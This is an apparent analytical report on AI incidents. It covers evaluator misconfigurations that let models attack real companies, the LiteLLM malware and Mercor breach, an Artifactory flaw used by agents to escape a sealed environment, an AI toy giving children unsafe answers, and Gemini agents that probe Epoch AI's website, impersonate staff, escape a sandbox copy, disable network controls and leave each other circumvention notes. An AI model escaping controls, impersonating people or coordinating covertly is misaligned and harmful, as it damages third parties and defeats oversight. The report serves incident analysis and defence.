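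At least one legislator still holds a laboratory responsible for tests that it hires an evaluator to run. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) acknowledges that Irregular had misconfigured the test, but questions Meta's containment, its detection of unusual behaviour and how it authorises tests with reduced safeguards. Anthropic accepts much the same view, and says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. This is sensible for a laboratory that wants to protect itself, but a laboratory can inspect only the tests that it commissions, not the ones that the same supplier runs for its competitors.

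### What only the supplier could see

Irregular estimates that the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. It typically runs thousands of simulations or more before a model's release, with results due in two or three days. At such a low rate, many customers' simulations would contain no incidents.

Take a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 and a customer with 5,000 runs. The chance that at least one of those runs contains an incident is

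1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^5,000 ≈ 0.39.

In the other 61 per cent of cases, the customer could read every transcript and correctly conclude that its model had attacked nobody, even though its environment had been open the whole time. For four such customers together, with 20,000 runs, the chance of at least one incident rises to about 86 per cent. (The calculation treats all runs as equally risky. In practice the risk was concentrated in particular exercises, which would leave some customers with several cases and others with none.)

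A supplier that can examine all its customers' runs is therefore much more likely to find a rare problem. Once it has found one case, it can look up which other customers used the same settings, which is quicker than reading transcripts.

Irregular had this advantage for months and did not find the problem. It says its logs consist largely of attacks, because the models are there to attack, so ordinary monitoring software flags legitimate behaviour as well. Justin Elze, of the security consultancy TrustedSec, criticised this explanation, telling The Record that this was essentially the job Irregular was supposed to be doing. The explanation is more convincing if the connection was open by default and the tests routinely used the internet, because traffic to a public address would then have been much harder to pick out. In an exercise that should have been sealed, any such traffic is suspicious,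 however aggressive the rest of the log looks.

AISI did better in this respect, although it had deliberately left its connection open. Its evaluation started on July 25, and security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on July 28. AISI contained the activity within roughly an hour but did not tell OpenAI until August 3.

The AISI case also shows that competitors' models can affect one another through a shared evaluator. During the tests, an agent from another laboratory publicly exposed an access token for the code-hosting site GitHub, and OpenAI's model found and used it. In OpenAI's transcripts, the token would have looked like a stray credential on the internet, but an evaluator with both laboratories' transcripts could work out where it came from.

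Irregular could also compare the models, which no laboratory can do from its own records. Google says that Gemini stopped in all three of its cases. Claude Opus 4.7 realised in all four of its runs that the target was real, and carried on. This might reflect a real difference between the models, or only the small number of runs and their different conditions. Irregular argues that the real domain was so poorly protected that the incident shows nothing notable about any particular model's capabilities or behaviour. That is fair for capabilities, but judging behaviour would require two numbers that Irregular has not published: how many runs of each model discovered the open connection, and how many of those left the real company alone.

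### Who received a warning

Irregular seems to have warned its customers privately quite fast. It says it notified all "relevant" laboratories in late July, which would be within four days of hearing from Anthropic. OpenAI says it was notified on July 29, and TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* reports that Google also heard from Irregular in late July. Irregular also told OpenAI about related incidents at other laboratories involving the same testing environment, so OpenAI knew the problem extended beyond its own account.

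By "relevant", Irregular could have meant every laboratory that had used an open environment, or only those whose models had broken into something. Every customer that had used an open environment needed a warning, even without a known incident, because its past runs still needed to be searched and the instructions it had written may have been false. Irregular has not published a list of the customers it notified or the text of any notice.

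Irregular said much less in public. Early in August, The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* reported that a spokesperson would not say whether Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were the only customers affected, because the investigation was continuing. Irregular later said it had already told Google by then. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* (2026) noted that Irregular's website listed Google as a customer, but an outsider could not have known that Google was affected.

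Irregular may have been leaving the announcement to Google. But it wrote in its August post that it had timed the post to follow public comments from "all relevant customers", although Google had not commented and would not for another five weeks. Later in the post, it wrote more accurately that the timing had allowed "some of the relevant parties" to finish their disclosures. Anyone who relied on the first statement would have thought the list of three laboratories was complete.

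Google said it kept the incident quiet because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). It did notify the authorities and make sure the three companies knew. But the claim that the checks worked is hard to accept, because Gemini stopped only after it had entered other companies' systems, and the isolation meant to keep it out had failed. Anthropic had also been reassured by a model that stopped, until it replayed the run and found that the model usually continued the attack. Google has not published a comparable test.

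Google's silence probably did little harm to the other affected laboratories, since they had already heard from Irregular. Other evaluation firms, and laboratories that don't use Irregular, had less information. The detail in Google's case that was useful to them is that a model can move from a fictional company's name to stolen or leaked credentials of unrelated companies.

The fix did not depend on anyone's announcement. Irregular disabled the affected evaluation, and a source in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) says it has since cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new process for containing them. Because Irregular runs the machines, that change applies to every customer at once, but it does not address earlier runs.

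### Contracts and notification

No contract between Irregular and a laboratory appears to be public, and none of the companies has cited a confidentiality clause as a reason for delay. It is not known whether such a clause held back a warning. The private notices are some evidence that none did. By August 4, before Meta or Google had made a public statement, Irregular had told OpenAI about incidents at "other labs", in the plural.

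The arrangements for sharing information seem to have been limited. Irregular wrote in August that companies need clearer ways to coordinate and should agree, before an incident happens, on a framework for sharing evidence such as transcripts. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on scope, isolation and monitoring with outside testers, and to set clearer processes for incident notification. Neither statement shows what the contracts required at the time, but companies with a well-tested procedure would have had less reason to make these statements.

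In May 2026, the month of Gemini's break-ins, participants at the NIST workshop on AI incidents asked for contracts with incident notification clauses and audit rights. With an audit right, a laboratory using Irregular could have tested the network connection before it sent a model into the environment. A notification clause would have required Irregular to report incidents it knew about, which it did anyway. The clause would not have produced an earlier warning, because Irregular did not know of any incidents until Anthropic found the first cases.

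If the clause covers only incidents involving the customer's own model, the supplier has no duty to warn a customer whose environment was open but whose model stayed inside it. A clause written for shared suppliers could take effect whenever a safeguard fails in an environment that several customers have used, whether or not any customer's model exploited the failure.

A short notice could list the affected exercises and versions, the dates between which they had internet access, and the kind of traffic to look for in old transcripts. Each customer could then tell whether it had used the faulty environment and which runs to search. The supplier would not have to share another customer's transcripts or name the model involved. Customers would probably still try to guess whose incident it was, because the supplier has so few large customers. The supplier could reduce such guessing by sending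 the notice as soon as it finds the open connection, before it knows whose models used it.

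## LiteLLM and Mercor: a compromised library and a breached data supplier

On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a software library that lets a program send requests to models from many providers. The library's maintainers soon told users which versions to look for, when they had been available and what traces they left, so companies could check whether they had installed one. The attackers used LiteLLM to get into Mercor, a firm that supplies training data to AI laboratories. Mercor's customers were less able to check for themselves, because most of the evidence was on Mercor's machines.

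LiteLLM saves developers from writing separate code for each model provider. A company can also run it as a gateway, a server that passes requests from all the company's programs to the providers. A gateway needs a key for every provider it connects to, which makes it attractive to thieves. Users and their automated systems normally install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week, according to the *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the public registry for packages written in the programming language Python.

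In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run the company behind LiteLLM, trace the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that the project used. They explain that the project had not fixed which version of Trivy it ran, and that the scan could read the project's publishing passwords. As far as they know, a compromised copy of Trivy gave those passwords to the attackers, who then uploaded their own packages directly to PyPI. The source code on GitHub stayed clean, so reviewing it would not have revealed the attack.

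The security firm HiddenLayer links the attack to a group called TeamPCP, which had compromised Trivy days before. The LiteLLM team was therefore using a shared component that had just been compromised elsewhere. If the team had heard about that compromise in time and replaced its publishing passwords, the attackers probably could not have uploaded anything.

### The affected versions and hours

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) identifies the poisoned versions as 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 and reports that they were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. But PyPI reports that 2 hours and 32 minutes passed between the upload and the quarantine that stopped further downloads.

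PyPI's figure of 152 minutes fits the download count better than 40 minutes does. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the two versions. Over 40 minutes, that would be nearly 3,000 a minute, while all versions of LiteLLM together normally reach about 1,700. Over 152 minutes, it is about 780 a minute, or 46 per cent of normal traffic. PyPI used this comparison to estimate that 40 to 50 per cent of installs did not specify a version and took the newest. A company that searched only the first 40 minutes would have missed nearly three quarters of the exposure period.

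The project's own test for users is more cautious and runs to 16:00 UTC, by which time its team and PyPI had deleted the packages. Users may be affected if any of the following is true:

- They installed or upgraded LiteLLM with pip, Python's standard installer, on March 24 between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC.
- They installed it without pinning it (fixing the exact version) and received 1.82.7 or 1.82.8.
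- They built a Docker image, a packaged copy of a program and everything it needs to run, during those hours with an unpinned LiteLLM inside.
- Another package in their project brought in LiteLLM without pinning it.

According to the advisory, users are not affected if they run LiteLLM's cloud service or its official Docker image, installed the library from the source code on GitHub, or stayed on version 1.82.6 or earlier throughout. A company has to check each machine against these conditions, because it may run its product on the official image while an engineer's laptop picks up 1.82.8 from somewhere else.

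### Screening for the library

A company can have LiteLLM installed without choosing it. The advisory mentions agent frameworks and other tools for connecting models to software, which may install LiteLLM as a dependency. A component inventory must include indirect dependencies to show these copies. PyPI recommends lock files, which record each package's exact version and a checksum, a short code that changes if the package's contents change. A search for LiteLLM should also cover laptops, test machines and build machines, which an inventory of the finished product may leave out.

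The next step is to match versions. The public vulnerability database OSV lists exactly the two bad versions in a machine-readable record, *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), which a scanner can automatically compare with an inventory. On a single machine, one pip command shows the installed version, but not earlier ones. If someone upgraded in April, the machine looks clean today even though its passwords may have been stolen in March.

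Build machines are harder to check, because many exist for only a few minutes. LiteLLM's advisory includes user-contributed scripts that search the logs of build jobs on GitHub and GitLab. By default, the scripts cover 08:00 to 12:44 UTC on the current day. A company running them later has to set the date to March 24. It should also move the end time to 16:00, because the default window may close before the quarantine, which came at about 13:11 if PyPI's count starts at 10:39. The scripts skip any job whose log has expired or is inaccessible, without a warning, so "No matches found" may only mean that the logs were unavailable.

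Install times can also mislead because many companies keep copies of outside packages in an internal repository. Such a repository could have fetched 1.82.8 during the attack and delivered it to a machine a week later. It is safer to treat any machine that installed a bad version as affected, whatever the date, and to use install times for machines whose version history is missing.

The reviewer can then look for traces of the malware. Version 1.82.8 added a file called litellm_init.pth to the folder where Python keeps its packages, but version 1.82.7 did not, so a machine without the file may still be compromised. Both versions carried code to collect passwords and keys and send them to an outside address that resembled one of LiteLLM's own. The advisory also lists a second suspicious address. HiddenLayer found that the malware also installed a backdoor, a hidden program that keeps checking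 for new instructions, and deleting LiteLLM would not remove it.

LiteLLM's maintainers tell anyone who installed or ran a bad version to treat every credential on the affected system as stolen, including those for cloud accounts, databases and other services unrelated to LiteLLM. An affected company should replace the credentials from a clean machine, because a backdoor on the old one could capture the new credentials too. It should also check whether attackers used the old credentials between March 24 and their replacement. PyPI notes that the attackers use stolen publishing keys to compromise further packages. Three days after LiteLLM, the same campaign compromised telnyx, a telephony library, so companies that had finished checking for LiteLLM had to check for telnyx as well.

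### VEX and code that runs without being called

A company that sells software containing LiteLLM also has to answer its customers. VEX, short for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange, is a standard format for stating whether a particular vulnerability affects a particular product. CISA's *VEX Use Cases* (2022), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, explains the four statuses with an imaginary company and Log4j, a logging library with a serious flaw. For an office assistant that includes LiteLLM, they would work roughly like this:

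- *Under investigation*: the seller has heard about the attack but does not yet know which version it shipped.
- *Affected*: the assistant includes 1.82.7 or 1.82.8.
- *Not affected*: it includes 1.82.6.
- *Fixed*: a new release of the assistant replaces the bad version with a clean one, such as 1.83.0.

CISA's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022) defines five standard reasons a seller can give for declaring a product "not affected". The last column below applies each reason to a product that shipped with LiteLLM 1.82.8.

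| Justification | Meaning | With LiteLLM 1.82.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Component not present | The product does not include the component | False, even if a later release removed it |
| Vulnerable code not present | The component is there, but without the faulty code | False, though true of 1.82.6 |
| Vulnerable code not in execute path | The product can never run the faulty code | False, for the reason below |
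| Vulnerable code cannot be controlled by adversary | An attacker cannot exploit the code without another flaw | No help, because the attacker wrote the code and it needs no further control |
| Inline mitigations already exist | Built-in protection completely prevents exploitation, and the user cannot turn it off | Hard to defend, because blocking outgoing traffic might stop the theft but would leave the malware running |

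The third justification is often sound. CISA gives the example of Heartbleed, a flaw in one function of the encryption library OpenSSL. Applications that used OpenSSL only to generate random numbers never called that function, so they were not vulnerable. A developer could apply the same reasoning to LiteLLM and conclude that its code never runs, because an agent framework installed it and the developer's product never uses it.

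The justification "we don't use it" is wrong for version 1.82.8. Python reads files ending in .pth whenever it starts and runs certain lines in them, whether or not the program uses the package that installed them. Any Python program started in that environment could set off the malware, including one that had nothing to do with AI. In 1.82.7, the malicious code was in the file for the gateway server and ran only if something loaded that file. The justification could hold for a product that never loaded it, but somebody would have to check that no other package did.

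CISA's definition allows for this, because it requires that the code can *never* run in the application, not just that the developer never calls it. But to apply the definition, the reviewer must know how the malware starts, and an inventory lists only the package and its version.

VEX can help with three of the four questions in an applicability review, but it does not tell a customer whether the incident has already happened on its own machines. This limit matters more for malware than for an ordinary flaw. An ordinary flaw does no damage until someone exploits it, so installing a fixed version in time usually solves the problem. The LiteLLM malware started stealing as soon as it ran, so a supplier can truthfully mark its new release as fixed even when attackers already have its customers' passwords.

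A VEX statement is also only a claim by its author. CISA tells readers that they may accept or reject it and that a status is not meant to end discussion. CISA's *When to Issue a VEX* (2023) calls publishing one a business decision for most suppliers, so a customer that finds no statement about its software cannot assume that the software is unaffected. CISA has since archived its paper on the five justifications as possibly outdated, but the codes are still in use, for example in Docker's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* documentation for its hardened images.

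### What Mercor's customers could find out

Mercor recruits experts in fields such as medicine, law and literature to produce data that improves AI models. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to Nolan's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026). By April 2, Mercor had confirmed a security breach connected with LiteLLM. It said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the compromise, had contained the problem quickly and had hired outside forensics experts, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*.

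The three laboratories responded differently, as far as outsiders could tell:

- Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely while it investigated. This comes from a WIRED report based on two unnamed sources, and Meta did not immediately answer Benzinga's request for comment.
- OpenAI kept its projects with Mercor going but opened an investigation. A spokesperson said the breach did not affect the data of OpenAI's users, and that the company was checking whether its proprietary datasets had leaked.
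- Anthropic made no statement that these reports could quote. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that it was investigating too.

OpenAI could rule out exposure of its user data but not of its datasets, probably because different companies held the evidence. If OpenAI never gave Mercor any user data, its own records are enough to show that the breach could not have exposed any. But Mercor did have material for OpenAI's training projects, and only Mercor's logs could show whether someone had copied it.

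Each laboratory could work out its worst-case loss by listing everything it had ever sent to Mercor or commissioned from it. It could also cancel any passwords that gave Mercor access to its systems, without waiting for anybody. To show that it had lost less than the worst case, it needed to know which of Mercor's machines had installed the bad version, which credentials were on them, what those credentials opened, and what the attackers did next. Even a perfect inventory of the laboratory's own components would not provide this information, because it does not cover a supplier's machines.

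Outside experts make the findings more credible, but they can work only with the logs that Mercor kept. "We found no evidence that anyone opened your files" is reassuring only if Mercor logged every access to those files. Mercor also has reason to word its findings carefully, because it has customers to keep and a class action to defend. A laboratory that relies on the findings should ask which systems and dates the logs cover, and ideally speak to the investigators directly.

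Meta's pause makes sense because it keeps new confidential material from reaching a company that may still have an intruder in its systems, although it does not protect what Meta had already sent. OpenAI's decision to continue is harder to assess from outside, since OpenAI may have had information from Mercor that the public did not, or may have had more to lose from stopping.

Mercor has acknowledged the breach, its connection to LiteLLM and the possible exposure of sensitive company and user data, but little else is confirmed. An extortion group's claims about what it stole are less reliable, because the group wants to be paid and gains from exaggerating. The Next Web reported that the attack exposed what may be the laboratories' training methods, but at the time OpenAI had said only that it was still checking. The class action reportedly concerns more than 40,000 people, but that figure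 comes from a lawsuit rather than a forensic investigation.

The public statements are about stolen data. A laboratory that trains models on Mercor's data would also want to know whether the intruders could have changed any of it. The laboratory could partly check this itself by comparing the files it received before March 24 with the copies Mercor still holds. For later deliveries, it would again need Mercor's help.

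If Mercor's figure of thousands of companies is even roughly right, a laboratory probably has other suppliers that installed the bad versions. It would be sensible for the laboratory to ask all its suppliers the same question without waiting for another one to appear in the news, starting with those that hold training data or passwords.

### The flaw in JFrog Artifactory

Artifactory, made by JFrog, is a program for storing and distributing software packages inside a company. OpenAI ran its own copy, which was the only network path out of the sealed environment in the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI's models escaped through a flaw in the program. Other laboratories could check their inventories for Artifactory only once they knew it was the product involved. In its original disclosure on July 21, OpenAI mentioned only a package proxy. JFrog identified its product on July 27, and OpenAI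 named it in an update the next day.

The delay is reasonable because naming a product before a fix exists helps attackers. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. JFrog applied the patch for its cloud customers and told companies that run their own copy to upgrade.

JFrog's advisories list 13 Artifactory flaws published on July 27, each with its own range of affected versions. A laboratory running version 7.133.15 would have been affected by nine of them. At the time, neither company had said which of the published flaws, if any, OpenAI's models had used. The Hacker News' *JFrog Confirms OpenAI Models Exploited Artifactory Zero-Day Before Hugging Face Breach* (2026) found that at least three of the records credit OpenAI researchers, but that does not connect those flaws to the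 incident. Only one of those three affected version 7.133.15.

This uncertainty hardly affected patching, because the laboratory could fix all of the flaws by upgrading. But for a retrospective search, the laboratory needed to know which flaws the models had combined. Otherwise it could not tell whether the same route had been open in its own environment, or which requests to look for in its old logs.

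A version check also goes out of date. On August 28 JFrog published another flaw, which it rated critical. Under default settings, an outsider who could reach the server might gain administrator rights without logging in. Version 7.161.16 had none of the flaws published on July 27, but it did have this one. Kovacs (2026), in *Critical JFrog Artifactory Vulnerability Reportedly Exploited in the Wild*, reports that attacks started within days. CISA added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities on September 2, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026). A laboratory that had upgraded and closed its review in July had to reopen it.

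The LiteLLM compromise and the Artifactory flaw require opposite approaches to installing updates. PyPI recommends a cooldown, in which a company waits a few days before installing any new release. A three-day wait would have kept out both poisoned versions of LiteLLM, which PyPI quarantined within three hours. The same wait in late August would have left an Artifactory server vulnerable just as attackers began to use the flaw. PyPI suggests letting security fixes skip the cooldown, which works as long as the company can tell a genuine fix from an ordinary release.

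Outsiders now have less information about Artifactory releases. By November 2026, JFrog's *Artifactory Self-Managed Releases* page carried only highlights of new versions, and customers had to log in to read the detailed notes. Customers can still check their own servers, but a laboratory that wants to assess a supplier's copy of Artifactory may have to rely on what the supplier tells it.

Part of the incident did not depend on a vulnerable software version. JFrog says that OpenAI's agents found a leftover upload credential and used it to turn the repository into a shared memory, where they could leave information for one another. Another laboratory with a fully patched Artifactory could have the same problem if its agents can write to a place that other agents read. An inventory would show that Artifactory is installed and up to date, but not who can write to it.

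### What an inventory can record about a model

Models fit an ordinary software inventory even less well. For a package like LiteLLM, a version number identifies the exact code, and an investigator can usually find the release that introduced a fault. An inventory can also list a model's name and version, and a checksum if the company has the model's files, which a company renting the model does not. But a trained model's behaviour depends on data and training that the version number does not describe. If a model flatters users or takes reckless steps to finish a task, nobody can find the faulty lines of code and search for them elsewhere.

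An AI bill of materials is meant to supply some of the missing information. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026), CISA said in 2023 that software bills of materials should cover models and their data, because AI is software. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum elements for such a document, its first guidance of this kind. They fall into seven clusters, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) explains that they supplement the usual software entries. The additions include a model's lineage (the earlier models it comes from), properties of its training, the origin and sensitivity of its datasets, and its protections against attacks such as hidden instructions.

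Applied to failures from this and earlier cases, the two kinds of record would show roughly the following.

| Failure elsewhere | Software inventory | AI bill of materials |
|---|---|---|
| Malware in LiteLLM 1.82.8 | The package and version | The same |
| Altered training data from a supplier such as Mercor | Nothing | Which datasets came from that supplier, if the entry on origin is detailed enough |
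| A fault in a model that other companies have adapted | At most the name of the adapted model | The model it comes from |
| An open internet connection at an outside evaluator | Nothing | Probably nothing, because the evaluator's machines are not part of the product |
| A model's willingness to do harm to finish a task | Nothing | At most, some facts about its training |

A software bill of materials for AI mainly helps a company find out whether it has the part that failed. A developer that learns of bad data from a supplier could use the record to find every model trained on it, which might otherwise take weeks of asking around. The developer would still have to test whether those models behave badly. In *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI expects the guidance to change as the technology does, but a longer list of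 components is unlikely to remove the need for testing.

Developers may also be reluctant to share these records. The Mercor breach put similar information at risk, and attackers could use a full list of a laboratory's data suppliers to choose their next target. A developer could keep the full record private and answer narrower questions from customers, such as whether a particular dataset was used to train the model they rent. VEX already allows something similar for software, since a supplier can state that a product is not affected by a vulnerability without publishing everything the product contains.

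## Faults in products built on another company's model: AI toys and Trajectory Labs

When a product built on another company's model fails, other companies using the same model know they share a component with it, but not whether that component failed. The fault may lie in the model, in the instructions, tools and filters the product's developer added, or in how people used the product. Outsiders can work out some of this from public accounts, and the other companies can find out much of the rest by testing their own products.

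### The Kumma bear

*Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), a report from the American consumer organisation Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), covered AI chatbots in toys alongside older hazards such as toxic materials. PIRG tested four AI toys marketed for children between 3 and 12: a stuffed rocket, two robots and Kumma, a teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy. According to the main findings, as quoted by Data Privacy and Security Insider, some of the toys talked in depth about sex, told the user where a child could find matches or knives, or acted dismayed when the user had to leave.

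Kumma, FoloToy's AI teddy bear, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Steps In After FoloToy's AI Teddy Bear Talks Inappropriate Sexual Topics*. Combs (2025) reports that PIRG found very few guardrails in the toy. It gave detailed instructions for lighting a match and, in some conversations longer than ten minutes, discussed a range of sexually explicit topics.

OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day after PIRG published. FoloToy stopped selling the bear for a while, carried out an internal safety audit and changed the toy. By December 2025 Kumma was on sale again, and PIRG reported that it no longer taught children to light matches or talked about sexual kinks. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, an Ars Technica article from that month, also reports PIRG's finding from wider testing that toy companies were adding guardrails that made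 their toys more suitable for children than ordinary ChatGPT but varied in effectiveness.

### What another toy maker could infer

Another company selling a toy built on GPT-4o could safely infer that the model could give such answers and that nothing on OpenAI's side had reliably stopped them. That gave the company good reason to test its own toy, including in long conversations. Some of the worst conversations had lasted more than ten minutes, and testing with single questions could miss a problem that builds up slowly.

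A toy explaining how to light a match does not show that GPT-4o was defective. The same explanation is a good answer for an adult with a camping stove, and OpenAI sells access to the model to companies with all kinds of users. The toy maker should adapt the model for small children because it knows they are the ones using the toy.

OpenAI seems to have taken this view. It told PIRG that it had "suspended this developer for violating our policies". But a policy violation could have several technical causes. FoloToy might have written no instructions for a young audience, written sensible ones that stopped working after ten minutes, or relied on a filter that missed these topics. Each would call for a different check at another toy maker, which can't tell from OpenAI's statement which one occurred.

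PIRG's retest doesn't show whether the fault was in the model or the product either. FoloToy had changed the toy, but OpenAI had also cut off FoloToy's access to GPT-4o, so the bear may have come back with a different model. If both the model and the product around it changed, outsiders can't tell which change helped. The name "GPT-4o" is also imprecise, because OpenAI's April 2025 update made the model much more flattering without changing its name. Two toys using "GPT-4o" could therefore have behaved differently.

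OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) notes that the toy bear Kumma talked about sex in depth when researchers prompted it. The prompting is relevant to how often such conversations would happen in a real home, but it is a weak defence for a toy. Children ask strange questions and repeat things they have heard, and the manufacturer knows this when it decides to sell to them.

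### Gemini agents on Epoch AI's website

The second case involves agents, which can do more damage than an AI toy. In October 2026 Trajectory Labs, an AI safety research company, tested how Google's new model Gemini 4 Argon would handle an impossible task. Trajectory Labs told the agents to find the official answers to ten problems from FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems developed by the non-profit Epoch AI, and never to stop or give up. According to Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni*, the ten problems did not exist.

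On October 20, about 40 agents began probing Epoch's live website for administrator passwords and evaluation records. Epoch noticed and opened a channel for the agents to message its staff. IT之家's *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 安全测试失控* reports that the agents sent 487 messages in three hours, some in the names of real Epoch employees, and made 36,411 requests to an address Epoch's staff had set up for them.

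Trajectory Labs found out by reading the agents' transcripts and told Epoch the next morning, according to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*. The two organisations agreed to continue on a local copy of the site. On October 23, some agents worked out that they were on a copy and got back to the real site. As Trajectory Labs blocked routes, the agents found new ones. From October 26, Epoch took part in further experiments knowing that the agents would have internet access. Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?* reports that Trajectory Labs suspended all its safety tests on November 2. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* counts three events in October and states that the agents accessed no private data.

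The agents also left messages for one another in a shared cache of software packages, explaining how to get around the restrictions. OpenAI's agents had done something similar with a package repository in July, so a developer that checked its own shared storage after that incident would have been prepared for this one.

Epoch relies on Trajectory Labs to identify the models that attacked it, and has not verified the identification independently. That is understandable, because a website's operator can see only the incoming requests. Trajectory Labs had the transcripts and had written the instructions. Google could presumably confirm the model from its API usage records.

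### How far the Gemini incident applies to other products

Trajectory Labs' setup was much closer to what a paying customer runs than those in the Irregular and AISI incidents. It used a publicly released model with the API's built-in safeguards on, for a task unrelated to cybersecurity. The laboratories that hired Irregular had switched off some of their models' safeguards for the tests, and the government tester AISI had disabled the filters that block malicious cyber activity, so a company with an ordinary product could dismiss those incidents as largely irrelevant to it.

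Anyone who saw the summer's incidents as a warning about capable agents with a task they could not complete and a working internet connection would have stopped Trajectory Labs' plan, but the plan would have seemed fine to someone who thought the warning was about cyber tests with weakened safeguards.

The agents' instructions are the main reason to doubt that the incident is strong evidence about other products. Trajectory Labs stresses that it never told the agents to break into a website or impersonate anyone. But it gave them a goal they could not reach and forbade them to stop. The honest response was to report that the problems did not exist, but an agent could well have interpreted that as giving up.

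Trajectory Labs varied one part of the set-up, the environment. It moved the agents from the live site to a copy, then tightened the network controls, and finally cut the agents off from the internet. Even then, they tried to disable a simulated network control, and TecnoAndroid reports that they succeeded in all three complete runs. An open connection therefore does not explain why the agents tried to get around restrictions, although it does explain why their actions affected Epoch. It is harder to separate the effect of the model from that of the instruction never to give up, because IT之家 describes no comparison in which the agents had a gentler instruction, a solvable task or a different model.

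Evidence from elsewhere suggests that the impossible task mattered a lot. AISI thinks the near impossibility of its challenge may have pushed agents to be more "creative", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. In Anthropic's simulations of an exercise with no permitted solution, Claude models often did serious harm. Mythos 5 did so far more often than the newer models, which suggests that the choice of model affects how often this happens. Models from three companies have now behaved like this when they could not finish a task properly.

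Another Gemini customer is unlikely to order its agents never to give up, but it may well have told them something milder, such as to keep working until the task is complete. Its users will accidentally give the agents impossible tasks, such as finding an invoice that was never issued or a report that a colleague deleted. If the agents can also browse the web and use stored passwords, the product has a weaker version of each condition in the experiment. That is enough reason to test the product, but not enough to assume that its agents will behave as badly as Trajectory Labs' did.

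### Rerunning the failure on one's own product

The most direct way to separate the causes is to put the reported inputs through one's own product and then change one part at a time:

1. Rebuild the reported inputs as closely as the public account allows.
2. Run them many times on the product exactly as customers have it, and count the failures.
3. Change the model version and leave everything else alone. Then restore it and do the same with the instructions, the filters and, for an agent, the tools.
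4. Repeat the comparisons of model and instructions with the filters off.

The number of runs matters because a model can respond differently to the same input. As with a search of old transcripts, finding no failures in a small sample proves little. If a toy fails in 2 per cent of conversations, a tester needs 149 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure.

Long conversations are hard to rerun on another toy. In a ten-minute conversation with a toy bear, most of what the child says is a reply to the bear. If another toy gives a different first answer, the child's next line may no longer make sense. The tester can paste in the original conversation, including the bear's answers, and see what its own product says next. This shows whether the product would continue the conversation in the same way, but not whether it would have reached that point by itself. To find that out,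 the tester needs a person or a second model to play the child and respond to what the toy actually says.

Step 4 is easy to leave out. Suppose a company makes a talking rabbit on the same model as a bear in the news, and holds 200 test conversations with each version of its product. The numbers are invented:

| Version tested | Unsafe conversations, filter on | Unsafe conversations, filter off |
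|---|---|---|
| As sold | 4 | 46 |
| Stricter instructions | 3 | 41 |
| Newer model version | 1 | 8 |

With the filter off, the newer model produces 8 unsafe conversations, compared with 46 for the older model, while the stricter instructions hardly help. The weakness is mostly in the older model, and the filter hides it by catching about nine in ten of the unsafe conversations. With the filter on, all three versions look about the same, and differences this small could easily be chance. If the company tested only with the filter on, it might conclude that neither the model nor the instructions matter much.

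This company could correctly say that its rabbit is much safer than the bear. It would also know that the rabbit's safety depends almost entirely on one filter, and that it should change the model first. If it had tested only the product as sold, it would have seen four failures and probably started rewriting the instructions.

Perplexity, an AI search company, tested the sandbox it had built for agents by running nine leading models in it. Daily AI in Testing Briefing's *Isolating, Automating, Observing, and Evaluating Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that no model broke out into the machine running the sandbox, but four got around the network restrictions, in 11 of 54 runs. The weakness was in Perplexity's restrictions, which the company fixed, but the other five models never exploited it.

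A company that had tested the same sandbox with one of those five models would have thought its restrictions were sound. If it later switched models and an agent escaped, it would probably blame the new model, although the hole had been there from the start. The clean results are also weak evidence about the five models. If Perplexity divided the runs evenly, each model had six, and six clean runs are compatible with a true escape rate of almost 40 per cent.

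AISI's incident allows the opposite comparison, because AISI gave the same challenge to several models. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, which points towards the model, since the task was the same. But one agent can account for several actions, so comparing the models requires the number of runs each one had and the number that went wrong.

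Rerunning an agent incident can also cause another one. Trajectory Labs' agents got from a copy of Epoch's website back to the real one, so using a copy does not by itself make the test safe. The company advises others who test models for misaligned behaviour to use fully isolated sandboxes, even when the model is public and the task is unrelated to cybersecurity. It admits that it ran experiments without the consent of the organisation they affected, and that it relied too heavily on the model's built-in safeguards without adding its own. It has started drafting safety standards for such experiments.

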